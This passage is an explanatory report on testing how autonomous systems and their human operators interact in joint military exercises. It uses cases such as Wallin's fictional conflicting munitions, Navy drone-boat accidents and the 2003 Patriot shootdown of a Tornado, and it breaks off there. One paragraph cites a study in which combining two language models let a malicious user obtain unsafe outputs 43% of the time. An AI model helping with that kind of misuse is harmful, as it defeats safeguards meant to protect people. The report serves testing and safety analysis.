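# Testing how autonomous systems and people work together in joint military exercises

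## What has to be tested, and why testing each system alone is not enough

A joint military exercise brings several armed services together to practise fighting as one force. These exercises now include autonomous systems, which are machines that choose their own actions towards a set goal without continuous human control. Examples are a surveillance drone that plans its own search and an uncrewed boat that steers itself around traffic. Some autonomous systems use machine learning, where software learns its behaviour from data, and others follow rules that a programmer wrote.

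Autonomous systems come from many makers, and different services and countries buy them. In an operation, they share airspace, roads, radio frequencies and targets with each other and with people. A system that did well in its own trials may do badly alongside other systems and people, or may make them do badly. The worst result is fratricide, a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. Other failures are less dramatic, such as when two drones search the same valley and nobody searches the next one. Autonomous systems are tested with each other and with the people who will work beside them to find such failures before they happen in an operation.

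An agent is anything in the exercise that perceives, decides and acts, such as a tank commander or a drone. A joint exercise involves several services, a multinational exercise involves several countries, and a multi-domain exercise involves several domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace). A large exercise can be all three. A system of systems is a group of systems that are built and managed separately but serve one mission.

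A test examines only the configuration present that day, meaning the exact set of systems, software versions, settings, connections and crews. Small differences between configurations matter. *Realizing the Potential of C4I* (1999), a National Research Council study of American military command and communications systems, describes visits to exercises where units struggled to work together because they had different versions of the same system. More recently, the US Air Force staged a simulated dogfight between an AI-flown aircraft and a piloted one. The two aircraft exchanged data directly the entire time, according to TWZ's *Making Sure Wingman Drones Don't Hit Their Crewed Companions Still A Challenge*, so the result is a poor guide to how the AI-flown aircraft would fight an opponent that sends it no data.

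### Tests, experiments and exercises

Test and evaluation (T&E) means collecting evidence about how a system behaves and judging it against stated criteria. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing generates data under stated conditions, and evaluation applies judgement to that data. Somebody, usually outside the test organisation, then weighs the evaluation against operational need, cost and schedule to decide whether to field the system. A system that does poorly in a test can therefore still be fielded, and that doesn't mean the test was flawed.

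An assurance case connects the test results to that decision through a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Richard and colleagues worry mostly about the link between the evidence and the claim. A test team may have a clear claim and plenty of results, and still lack a good reason to think that the results carry over from the test range to the battlefield. This is a current problem. In June 2026 the US Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) launched Agent Network, in which AI agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options, and it promised rigorous testing throughout. Keeping such a promise depends on the argument as much as on the amount of testing.

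In the Defense Acquisition University's *Middle Tier of Acquisition (MTA)* guidance, an experiment uses prototypes to test hypotheses, while a demonstration has the narrower purpose of showing that a prototype can do what its developers built it to do. For example, an army might run an experiment to learn whether a company with ten scout drones can hold a wider front, and even an unexpected result would be useful.

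An exercise trains forces. The National Academies' *The Role of Experimentation in Building Future Naval Forces* (2004) reproduces the official American definition of a field exercise, in which one side uses real troops and weapons under simulated war conditions and the other side may exist only on paper.

Armed forces have usually run training and research events separately, but they have also tried to combine them. ALSSA, an American centre for doctrine shared among the services, describes how the US Army in 2018 picked the exercise Orient Shield 19 and the experiment Cyber Blitz 19 as candidates for a combined pilot. Combining them is attractive because assembling that many people and machines only for a test would be very expensive. But the purposes of training and testing clash. If a drone strays into an artillery lane, the exercise director will want to move it and carry on, because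 thousands of soldiers are there to train, while a tester will want to know why it strayed and whether it would do so again. A smooth exercise also doesn't count as a passed test if nobody wrote down beforehand what would count as failure.

### Building up from the parts

Developmental testing takes place during design, to find and fix faults, and operational testing comes later, with typical users under realistic conditions. Testing normally moves from small parts to larger systems, and the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) sets out this sequence for autonomous systems. Testers begin with an isolated component, such as a target detector and the camera that feeds it. They then test an assembly, such as all the software that works out what surrounds the vehicle. Finally, they test the complete platform and teams of platforms.

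Testers start small because they cannot try everything. The guidebook puts the possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, enemy action and friendly forces in the billions or trillions. A computer simulation can run through huge numbers of them, but it relies on simplifying assumptions. Operational tests are far more accurate, but they are slow and expensive, and each one covers very few combinations. Live, virtual and constructive (LVC) events fall between the two. They link real people in real equipment, real people in simulators, and simulated people in simulated equipment. It makes sense to use simulations to find conditions in which the outcome is in doubt, and then run operational tests in those conditions.

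All this saves effort only because of an inference. Each level of assembly inherits confidence from the level below, so that testers at the new level need to check only what the new level adds. Richard and colleagues identify two conditions on which the inference rests:

- A component's tested behaviour must still describe it once engineers have embedded it in something larger.
- The behaviour of the whole must follow from the behaviour of the parts and their specified interactions.

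Both conditions hold well enough in ordinary engineering. For example, the interface between an altimeter and the autopilot it feeds is specified as height in metres, sent at a set rate and within a set range. Using this specification, a tester can feed the autopilot every kind of reading the altimeter could send, including wrong ones, before the two are connected. Once connected, the autopilot will receive few kinds of reading that were not tested, and an engineer can work out on paper roughly how the pair will behave.

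When an interface connects two agents, it is an output that one of them produces at run time rather than a fixed specification. For example, a scout drone's software sends a planning agent a report of what it has found, and the planner acts on its interpretation of that report. When the planner is tested alone, the testers choose the reports. In service, what the reports include, omit or overstate depends on what the scout has encountered that day. The planner may therefore never again face the conditions it was tested under. Nobody can predict how far its behaviour will depart from the test results, or identify the integration decision that caused the departure.

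Memory makes this problem worse because an agent that accumulates context during a mission is no longer the same system that testers examined on its own, even if its software has not changed. Agents that share a memory can all change together, and someone who watched only one of them would miss the shared change.

Reasoning from the parts to the whole fails for a related reason. To predict how a system will behave, an engineer needs to know how its parts affect one another, and the connections between agents form while the system is running. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with a planning system that assigns supply, strike and intelligence collection to three separate software agents, then merges their answers. Each answer is sound on its own, but the three may rest on different assumptions about where friendly forces are and what timetable they are following. Testing a single agent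 could not reveal this defect, because it arises only when the answers are merged.

That example is invented, but Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that measured a similar effect. A malicious user obtained unsafe outputs 43% of the time by combining two language models, compared with less than 3% when using either model alone. The experiment tested deliberate misuse, so the 43% figure does not apply to military teams. It does show that systems can do well in separate tests and still do badly together.

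Richard and colleagues inferred their conclusion from the properties of the systems and from descriptions of test methods; they did not demonstrate it in operational tests. It covers agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals, use tools and retain context, but not rule-based machines or older kinds of machine learning. Many military drones are of those simpler kinds, and the argument applies to them less strongly. A rule-based drone that reports a position in a fixed format leaves less room for interpretation than one that reports in sentences, so testing it alone shows more about how it will work with other systems. But which position it reports, and when, still depends on a situation that no tester arranged.

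The Department of Defense takes a compatible view of autonomous systems in general, including rule-based ones. It says in its guidebook that integration testing is "necessary but not sufficient" for determining how systems will work together in an operational setting and detecting all potential emergent behaviour. Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that appears only when the parts interact, so tests of the separate parts do not show it. Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, already requires testers to analyse emergent behaviour.

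Some testing of the whole assembly is necessary, but it is not enough on its own. Ten systems that may each run one of three software versions give 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, configurations, even before anyone varies the weather, the enemy or the crews. The effects can also be hard to detect, and Richard and colleagues cite a finding that seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the variation between runs. Planners would learn very little from a single joint trial of such a design, however realistic it was.

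### Two munitions and one vehicle

Josh Wallin's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, opens with a fictional case set in 2035 that needs no exotic AI. A surveillance drone at 5,000 metres over eastern Europe spots what looks like an enemy tank among trees. A commander sends two loitering munitions, drones that can wait in the air for a target and then strike it. They come from different manufacturers, because nothing else was available. On the approach, one classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank and the other as a friendly personnel carrier, both with high confidence. Jamming has cut the munitions off from their operators, their batteries are running low and the vehicle is about to move.

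The two munitions can exchange their classifications without trouble, and each may be performing as well as it did in its own tests, but they have no shared rule for what to do when their classifications conflict. Wallin considers three possibilities. The surveillance drone's original identification might count most, since the drone could be expected to carry the best sensors. Any doubt at all might be enough to call off the strike. Or each munition might follow its own logic, in which case one of them may attack.

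Separate tests cannot fill this gap, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose tests found that each munition mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy one 2% of the time. If the pair strikes only when both classify a vehicle as hostile, its error rate could be anything from zero to 2%. If one hostile classification is enough, the rate is between 2% and 4%. The exact rate in each case depends on how often the two munitions misclassify the same vehicles. If their errors were independent, the rates would be 0.04% and 3.96%. But classifiers trained on similar pictures will tend to misclassify the same vehicles, and Richard and colleagues warn that fleets built on one or two underlying models can fail together.

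The cautious rule has drawbacks too. If each munition fails to recognise a real tank 10% of the time, a pair that must agree before attacking will miss between 10% and 20% of tanks, depending on how much their errors overlap. An enemy who can fool one munition can also stop both from attacking. Neither manufacturer's test report covers the overlap or the agreement rule, so testers have to put both munitions in front of the same vehicles.

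Interoperability is the ability of systems and forces to exchange information and act together towards a common task. The word tends to cover both technical and behavioural interoperability without distinguishing them. Wallin's munitions have technical interoperability, the ability to exchange information, but lack behavioural interoperability, the compatibility of what systems do and decide in a shared space. Even the technical part is hard. In an example from the National Research Council, a sensor passes a target's coordinates to a missile launcher that uses a different mathematical model of the Earth. The coordinates arrive intact but must be converted before anyone can safely use them.

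The vocabulary in this field is not settled. *Interoperability for Autonomy* (2024), a conference paper that compares four software architectures for autonomous systems, states that definitions of interoperability are vague and that writers confuse it with related terms. Interoperability is also a matter of degree. Wallin places systems on a continuum according to their interoperability with each other, which makes sense because a munition may be perfectly compatible with one partner and hazardous beside another.

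Crewed forces have less of this problem because people fill the gaps. Two pilots who disagree about a vehicle share the same training, can talk by radio and have some sense of when to back off. When it announced Wallin's report, CNAS (2025) said that autonomous systems, unlike people, cannot fall back on informal coordination, so developers have to program the coordination in beforehand, even when the systems come from different vendors. *Insights for the Third Offset*, from the American defence research organisation CNA, had already warned that interoperability, a persistent difficulty for the Pentagon, could be even harder with autonomous systems.

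As a remedy, Wallin recommends that the Pentagon explore developing behavioural standards. Existing technical standards mostly govern how machines communicate. Behavioural standards would govern how they act around one another, much as shared tactics and procedures do for human operators. They would cover, for example, how machines keep clear of each other's movements and fire without waiting for a human to intervene. Wallin also wants developers to share simulation tools, reasoning that firms that use the same simulated environment will gradually make more compatible products, even if they never talk to each other.

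### How much standards can settle

People who work on common interfaces have a good reply to all of this, which is that most interactions become predictable if every system has the same well-made interface and the force is designed with care. Yamada and Schaefer, who work in industry, cite the example of USB in War on the Rocks. That connector standard let devices from competing manufacturers work together and sped up their adoption. They want a universal layer for messages and tasks, as Smith summarised for the trade site ExecutiveBiz, and procurement programmes that enforce it. They would also prepare operators to interpret what autonomous systems do.

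The approach is already being put into practice. In February 2026, the US Air Force publicly validated a common autonomy architecture across several of its collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside piloted fighters, according to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II* (2026).

History gives the reply some support as well. During four joint exercises in 1996 and 1997, the American military's Joint Interoperability Test Command identified 43 significant interoperability problems involving 15 command systems and weapons. The National Research Council, which took the figures from a government audit, noted that these problems could have cost lives and that most of them came from software faults specific to one system. Faults like that are just what a strict standard and a conformance test ought to catch. (Then again, it was in joint exercises that the testers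 identified them.)

Careful design can also remove interactions altogether. The National Research Council pointed out that not every system on a battlefield needs to work with every other. Keeping two drones in separate blocks of airspace, for example, removes most of the risk of collision without sophisticated software. Designers can also put hard limits on single actions. Richard and colleagues describe checkers that block an agent's action before it happens if, for instance, that class of action needs prior authorisation and none has been given.

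So the reply works for whatever a designer can state in advance, which is a great deal, but it does not solve the problem of the two munitions. A common interface would guarantee that "friendly" means the same thing to both of them, but it would not settle what they should do when one reports "friendly" and the other "hostile". That requires a standard for behaviour. Wallin and the advocates of common interfaces are therefore closer than they may seem, because he wants standardisation to go further than they have taken it so far.

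Even a good behavioural standard would need a joint test, because people can only write rules for situations they foresee. The National Research Council expected commanders to combine forces and weapons in unplanned ways, and to have less time during a deployment to fix incompatibilities. Collision avoidance illustrates the difficulty. Engineers have worked on automatic "sense and avoid" systems for aircraft for decades, but TWZ notes that they have concentrated on controlled airspace, which is very different from air combat. The US Marines still struggle to keep wingman drones from hitting the crewed aircraft they accompany.

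Multinational forces face a version of the problem that standards cannot remove, because allies keep their own rules for opening fire, which follow from their own laws and politics. Global Security Review's *Allied autonomy is creating a new seam in extended deterrence* describes a coalition formation in which some systems would engage a contact under one nation's rules while others held fire under another's. The governments intend that difference, so engineers have no authority to remove it with a common standard. Exercise planners can still test its effects, such as whether a system that holds fire is in its partner's line of fire, or whether only some of the systems fire when a commander asks for a coordinated strike.

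## How machines change each other's behaviour

One machine can affect another by sending it information or by changing something that the other machine senses or needs. Testers control both of these influences when they test a machine alone, so the failures below tend to appear only once it runs alongside others.

### One aircraft, two tracks

A track is a system's running record of one object, including its position, speed and identity. Ships and aircraft exchange tracks over data links, so one can act on an object that only another has detected. CNA's *Navy Interoperability* describes a hypothetical case in which a destroyer, a radar aircraft and a fighter all follow one incoming jet and exchange data about it. Each displays a different position, course or identity for the jet, and one displays two jets. None of the officers who have to react knows that the displays disagree. CNA considers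 such cases very common.

Problems between systems arise because each one processes shared messages in its own way, even when every message is supposed to meet the same standard. Suppose a ship treats two reports as one aircraft if they lie within 300 metres of each other. If a partner's reports are off by 400 metres, the ship will display one aircraft as two, even though that error might be harmless when the partner operates alone. Widening the limit to 500 metres removes the duplicate, but then two real drones flying 400 metres apart merge into one. There may be no setting that suits every partner.

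Testing one system's sensors will not reveal this disagreement. In 1984 a CNA team testing Aegis, a combat system for warships, found that it was excellent at tracking aircraft but much less effective at sharing those tracks over data links. The disagreement is also hard to see during an exercise, because each screen looks reasonable to its operator. CNA therefore posts an analyst on each platform and records what the operators could see. Back on shore, the analysts compare the recordings with each other and with GPS data from the aircraft.

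A human operator who notices an extra track can ask about it over the radio. An autonomous air-defence system might instead send two interceptors after one drone. If two drones appear as one track, it might intercept only one of them.

An inaccurate picture of nearby aircraft has already led a warship to shoot down a friendly jet. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 returning to its carrier. The cruiser's screens had shown the returning jets as unknown contacts, according to The Washington Times (2025). Citing the investigation, Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) reports that the data link between the ships and the jets had been degraded for weeks, as had the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft. Some of that was ordinary equipment failure, which a check of the identification system alone could have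 found.

Better standards have helped with track disagreements, but not permanently. CNA's work in the 1990s contributed to a track-matching algorithm that nearly all American and allied weapons systems now use. A decade later, new disagreements appeared because systems interpreted that standard differently and used several data links at once.

The current approach is to send everything through one hub. At the American counter-drone exercise Falcon Peak 26.2 in September 2026, at least 20 vendors had to feed their sensor data and tracks into Lattice, a command-and-control platform made by Anduril (Vincent, 2026, *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*). A hub connects 20 vendors with 20 links instead of the 190 needed to connect them all directly to each other, but the hub's software must still match tracks that belong to the same drone. Vincent mentions no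 failures but gives no count of duplicate or merged tracks, which readers would need to judge how well Lattice did this.

### Competing for space, targets and spectrum

Machines can also get in each other's way even when they have identical information about their surroundings. Two strike drones that each attack the nearest enemy vehicle will both attack the same one if they approach from the same side. A drone following this rule would score well when tested alone, but in an exercise the two drones would hit one vehicle twice and leave another untouched.

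*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026) measured competition of this kind among language-model agents that had to divide up goals without discussing them. Trials with seven models produced 8,511 conflicts, nearly all over goals. With five of the models, the agents' independent decisions agreed in the first round more than 90% of the time. With the other two, both Llama models, they agreed in only 70.7% and 60.6% of conflicts, and some conflicts were settled by a random draw.

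Agents that usually agree can still work together poorly. Agents running on Qwen2.5-VL agreed 95.9% of the time but got into 1,497 conflicts, more than twice as many as agents running on the Gemma 4 models, and their teams took longer to finish. A tester who recorded only how well the agents settled conflicts would have missed how many they caused.

Conflicts over radio spectrum are harder to observe than conflicts over space or targets. A drone's data link may work on a quiet test range but fail when a jammer or another drone's link uses the same frequencies. The drone's log will record only a lost link, which can have many causes. To find the conflict, testers must compare that log with the times when the other equipment was transmitting.

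### Two accidents with drone boats

In August 2025 Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy tests off California. A fault in one system or a mistake by one person accounted for a good part of each, so neither is proof that autonomous systems interact badly.

In the July accident, a drone boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. One boat came from Saronic and the other from its rival BlackSea. The stall was a single-system fault, since the boat would presumably have stalled with no other boat nearby. The collision is harder to classify. *New video shows rare drone-on-drone boat collision off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes video of the moving boat approaching at high speed and apparently continuing on its course after the impact.

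The cause isn't clear from either account, but replacing the stalled boat with an empty hull would be a simple way to separate the possibilities. If the moving boat hits the hull too, its obstacle avoidance is faulty, and a cheap test of that boat alone could have found the fault. If it avoids the hull but hits a stalled drone boat, the problem involves both boats. The moving boat might, for instance, rely on position messages that a stalled boat no longer sends.

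The other accident happened on 23 June, when a support boat was towing a BlackSea drone boat out of a harbour. The drone suddenly accelerated, capsized the support boat and threw its captain into the water. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that an "inadvertent command" had turned the engine on (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*). According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), someone on the dock had accidentally switched off a safety lock, and the drone had gone into autonomous mode, in which it had to stay 80 metres from every other object.

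So the accident began with one person's mistake, but the rule and the towline made it worse. A boat on a line shorter than 80 metres cannot follow an 80-metre rule, however hard it accelerates. The rule may have been fine at sea, where the designers meant the boat to use it. The conflict between the rule and the towline would explain why the drone sped away and veered from side to side, though Manson writes that nobody knows why it then turned back towards the towboat. After the accident, the boats gained a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of their mode. These changes make the mistake less likely, but they don't settle what an autonomous boat should do when it is tied to something.

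Reuters' source, who had direct knowledge of the accidents, blamed both on a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. If that is right, parts from different companies failed to work together within a single boat. Testing one system would have revealed the problem only if that system was the complete boat with the same software.

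### Feedback between decision rules

In feedback, one machine's output changes another machine's output, which then changes the first machine's. For example, two warning systems might each measure a threat level *s* and report that reading plus a fraction *g* of the other's latest report, because the other system's alarm is some evidence of danger.

Each system reports *s* when it runs alone. When the systems run together, their reports settle at a level *x*, where *x* = *s* + *gx*, so *x* = *s*/(1 − *g*). This level is 2*s* at *g* = 0.5 and 10*s* at *g* = 0.9. If *g* is 1 or more, there is no stable level, and the reports climb until something stops them, such as the top of the scale.

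The reports take time to level off, which can mislead a tester. With *s* = 10 and *g* = 0.5, they run 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and soon come very close to their limit of 20. With *g* = 0.9, they start 10, 19, 27.1 and the limit is 100. The tenth report is only about 65, so a test that stopped there would understate the final level by about a third.

A test of one warning system won't show any of this, because the tester supplies the partner's report and that report doesn't respond. Given a fixed report of 10, with *g* = 0.9, the system returns 19 every time, so it looks stable and predictable. An engineer who knew both systems' rules could work out the danger on paper. When the systems use different fractions, the danger depends on whether the product of the two is below 1, and neither maker can calculate that product from its own design.

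Each added system makes the problem worse by more than the one before. If each system adds 30% of every other system's report to its own, two systems settle at about 1.4*s*, three at 2.5*s* and four at 10*s*, where *s* is the level one system would report alone. With five, the reports never settle at a stable level. A successful trial with three systems would therefore be a poor guide to a deployment with five.

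The same equation can describe radios. Many radios raise their power when there is interference, so two on nearby frequencies can each make the other raise its power further. Here *s* is the power a radio needs in a quiet channel, and *g* depends on how strongly the other radio's signal leaks into that channel.

Real decision rules are usually more complicated, with thresholds, delays and upper limits, so feedback in an exercise may look like two systems stuck at maximum alert, or two vehicles that repeatedly give way to each other. Behaviour that continues when nothing outside the machines is driving it suggests feedback. At *g* = 1, for example, the two warning systems would stay at whatever level they had reached even after the threat had gone. Testers can check quickly by cutting the link between the machines for a minute.

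### Errors that gain authority, and plans that clash

An error can grow as machines pass it along, even without a feedback loop. Richard and colleagues describe errors that seem more credible each time another agent relays them. Suppose a scout drone glimpses a vehicle, which raises the estimated chance that it is a missile launcher from 50% to 60%. The scout informs two other drones, and all three report the launcher to a planning agent. If the planner treats the reports as three independent sightings, it will calculate a 77% chance. Five such reports would raise the figure to 88%, even though they would all be based on the scout's single glimpse.

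No agent in this chain has malfunctioned. The relaying drones passed on what they received, and the planner's arithmetic would be correct if the sightings were independent. Testers checking the planner alone would probably write independent reports for it. In an exercise, the warning sign is confidence that rises as a report moves away from its source, without any new observation.

Richard and colleagues add that whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. Checking each message on arrival helps only partly. A checker can reject malformed messages and impossible values, but a message such as "launcher at this grid reference" can pass even when no launcher is there. An agent's memory can also carry errors forward. In one of their scenarios, a system maintains a picture of the battlefield across changes of watch and hands over its past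 inferences mixed with its observations, and the officer coming on duty cannot tell them apart.

The Australian Army is preparing to combine ground and air robots with soldiers in reconnaissance teams. *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, an article in the Army's journal, warns that a malfunction or deviation by one agent can snowball through the others. The warning is based on how such teams are organised rather than on trial data, so it explains how a failure could spread between agents that depend on each other, but not how often this happens.

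Plans can conflict even when nobody has made an error, as in the earlier example of merged supply, strike and intelligence plans. A supply planner might schedule a convoy to cross a bridge at 06:00, while a strike planner schedules the destruction of the same bridge at 05:30 to stop an enemy advance. Neither plan has to include the assumptions about the bridge on which it is based.

Military staffs catch many such clashes by talking to each other while they plan. Richard and colleagues point out that when software merges the plans instead, staffs lose those conversations and the checking they provided. In an exercise, the clash may appear as a unit waiting for something that will never arrive. Staffs can find it with less effort by comparing the plans' assumptions about places, times and shared equipment before anyone moves.

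Repeated trials matter because a planner built on a language model can produce a different plan each time from identical inputs. Two planners may therefore work together in one trial and clash in the next. Ten clash-free trials don't rule out frequent clashes, since two planners that clash 26% of the time would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing ten trials without a clash.

### Machines built on the same model

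One way to reduce disagreements is to build every machine on the same model. Two copies of one classifier would disagree about a vehicle less often than the two munitions in *Lessons in Learning* did, but they would share more of their mistakes, and testing one copy cannot show this. In an exercise, the signs of a shared failure are that several machines go wrong at the same moment for the same reason, perhaps an unusual type of camouflage, and that adding more machines doesn't help.

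Thinking alike also affects how machines divide up work. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same language model play simple games with each other. Identical reasoning helped when both players needed to choose the same action, since the copies tended to settle on the same obvious choice. It hindered them when they needed to choose different actions, and several models did badly. The military equivalent would be two identical vehicles that meet at a narrow bridge and both go, or both wait.

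The advantage didn't carry over reliably to larger teams either, so copies that cooperate well in pairs may not do so in groups. A designer can fix the bridge problem by numbering the vehicles and letting the one with the lower number go first, as long as every vehicle on the bridge follows the same rule.

Buying from several suppliers reduces the risk of shared failures, but machines will more often have to work with systems they have never operated with before.

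### Familiar and unfamiliar partners

Some autonomous systems learn by practising together. Each adapts to changes in the other's behaviour, and they develop habits that fit each other, many of them arbitrary. For example, two drones might learn that whichever banks left first will take the northern target. Nobody wrote this rule or knows it exists, and it works well until one of the drones flies with a partner from another maker that hasn't learned it.

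Researchers study this problem under the names "ad hoc teamwork" and "zero-shot coordination", where "zero-shot" means that the partners have not practised together. In a typical experiment, they train several agents separately with the same method, then compare how each scores with its training partner (self-play) and with the others (cross-play).

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, did this with ten agents in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen to prepare and deliver soup. They also trained a second group on a wider range of situations. The average scores were as follows.

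| Kitchen | Familiar partner | Unfamiliar partner | Familiar, wider training | Unfamiliar, wider training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

With ordinary training, unfamiliar partners made almost no difference to the score in two of the kitchens but cut it by nearly two thirds in Counter Circuit. A team that works well with unfamiliar partners in one setting may therefore do badly with them in another, and a tester who used only Cramped Room would have missed the problem.

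The wider training shows why the teams failed. Gessler and colleagues started some practice games from situations that had come up between mismatched partners, but each agent still practised only with its own partner. The agents therefore had no chance to agree on habits with other partners, yet most of the loss disappeared. Much of the trouble was apparently that a stranger stood in a place or moved at a time the agent had never seen before. This is easier to fix than a clash of conventions, but it isn't the whole problem. Gessler and colleagues also built harder kitchens, where partners have to work out a way of signalling as they go, and wider experience was not enough in those.

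Practising with many partners also helps. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, used a game with two goals, in which two agents score only if they stop at the same one. Agents that had practised with a single partner in many settings did well with new goal locations but worse with new partners. When the partner and the location were both new, they scored about half as much as agents that had practised with varied partners in varied settings. A buyer could reasonably ask a maker how many kinds of partner its system has trained with.

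### Reading a partner table

Average scores can hide large differences between pairs. In Counter Circuit, the unfamiliar pairs averaged 59, but most did poorly or failed completely while some did well. A table with a cell for every pairing shows these differences. The invented example below covers four makers and gives the percentage of missions that each scout completed with each strike drone.

| | Striker A | Striker B | Striker C | Striker D |
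|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scout A** | 92 | 88 | 35 | 60 |
| **Scout B** | 90 | 91 | 31 | 58 |
| **Scout C** | 40 | 38 | 93 | 62 |
| **Scout D** | 85 | 84 | 87 | 61 |

Each maker's own pair is on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. These cells average 84%, and the others average 63%. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) explain that a large gap between the two averages is a sign of reliance on arbitrary conventions.

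In this table, striker D does badly with every scout, including its own, so it probably has a fault that its maker could find without anyone else's drone. A and B work well together, and so do C's own scout and striker, but C fails with both A and B, whether it supplies the scout or the striker. This interaction failure would not show up in a report on any of these makers' own pairs. Scout D does well with strikers A, B and C, so it seems worth finding out what it does differently.

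The choice of partners matters as much as the scores. Wolski and colleagues asked whether agents trained several times from the same code are too similar to stand in for agents built by different engineers. They made 11 working versions of one training method. Pairs from different versions scored 4.85 on average, against 4.89 for pairs from the same version. The difference is negligible, which helps researchers who lack the resources to build more than one version. But all 11 versions used the same method on the same game, and rival defence companies won't have agreed to use the same method.

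*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) argues for a stricter test because agents trained with the same method may have hidden knowledge about each other. It scores each agent with 40 partners from four other training methods, none designed for working with strangers. This test seems closer to what a joint exercise needs.

Systems built on language models may work better with unfamiliar partners than older learning agents do. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested teams that mixed two models in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. The mixed teams scored higher than teams of only the weaker model and lower than teams of only the stronger one, whereas older agents typically do much worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. The evidence from mixed teams is preliminary and covers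 only one pair of models. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that skill at a task does not guarantee skill at coordinating on it. Some models were better at coordinating than at the basic task, while others made progress on the task without achieving lasting coordination.

A partner table also relies on each partner staying the same during the test. *NestRL* (2026) used a cooking task to study partners that adapt in return. A language-model agent succeeded every time with partners that didn't adapt, 89% of the time with adaptive partners that could all cook every recipe, and only 33% of the time with adaptive partners whose abilities differed. An agent that had trained against adaptive partners succeeded 77% of the time in that last case. Drones from different makers will usually have different abilities, so if they also keep learning in service,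 the 33% result is the more worrying precedent. Testers who fill in a table for such systems should record how many missions each pair had already flown together, because the score may change as they fly more.

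## How people and machines change each other's behaviour

People are usually the most adaptable partners an autonomous system has in an exercise. Someone who has supervised a drone for a month will check some of its reports closely and pass others on after a glance. The drone's past performance shapes these habits, which then determine how much the drone is allowed to do.

Much depends on the form of control. Under in-the-loop control, the machine waits for a person to approve each important action. Under on-the-loop (or supervisory) control, it acts unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that people are very poor at supervising, even though it looks like less work. Hawley is an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot, the US Army's air- and missile-defence system.

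A supervisor has less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to watch, and may watch them for hours before anything happens. One general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The panic comes from losing situation awareness, the knowledge of what is happening nearby and what is likely to happen next. Operators who have not been following events closely take longer to notice a problem and to take control, and their manual skills also fade.

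A machine can act too quickly for its operator to stop it. Suppose an air-defence system fires 15 seconds after it classifies a target. If the operator needs 8 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to check it against another source and 4 to cancel the shot, the cancellation will come 7 seconds too late, a problem that testing the cancel button alone would not reveal.

Long runs of good performance encourage operators to over-rely on a system and accept output they should check. Under-reliance can be just as harmful, because a crew that insists on checking every missile in a mass attack may not be able to keep up.

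The same defect in a machine can lead people to rely on it too little or too much. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, describe an imaginary airport where software recommends a new landing order whenever an aircraft makes an unplanned request. If the recommendation is too hard to understand in the time available, some controllers will start ignoring the software, and others will follow it without understanding it. A test of the software alone might show that its advice is hard to understand, but not whether controllers will ignore it or follow it anyway.

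Automation also changes who talks to whom. The Department of Defense points out in its guidebook that operators have traditionally worked together to draw lessons from their missions, and that an autonomous system cannot join in. During a mission, if a drone replaces one of two helicopters searching a valley, the remaining pilot has to call the drone's supervisor, who may be busy with five other drones.

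### Two Patriot shootdowns in 2003

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each shot. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Its engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely.

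When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But a ballistic missile attack leaves too little time for a person to handle each step, so crews turned automatic mode on against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Hawley, the war left the Army too confident in the system. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

On 22 March 2003, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both men aboard. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery, according to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*. They did not have the fullest available picture of the aircraft around them.

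The Tornado carried identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers a coded radio query to show that an aircraft is friendly. The equipment had probably lost power, but FlightGlobal (2004) reports that it seemed to the jet's crew to be working. The Patriot system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew thought a missile was heading for them and fired.

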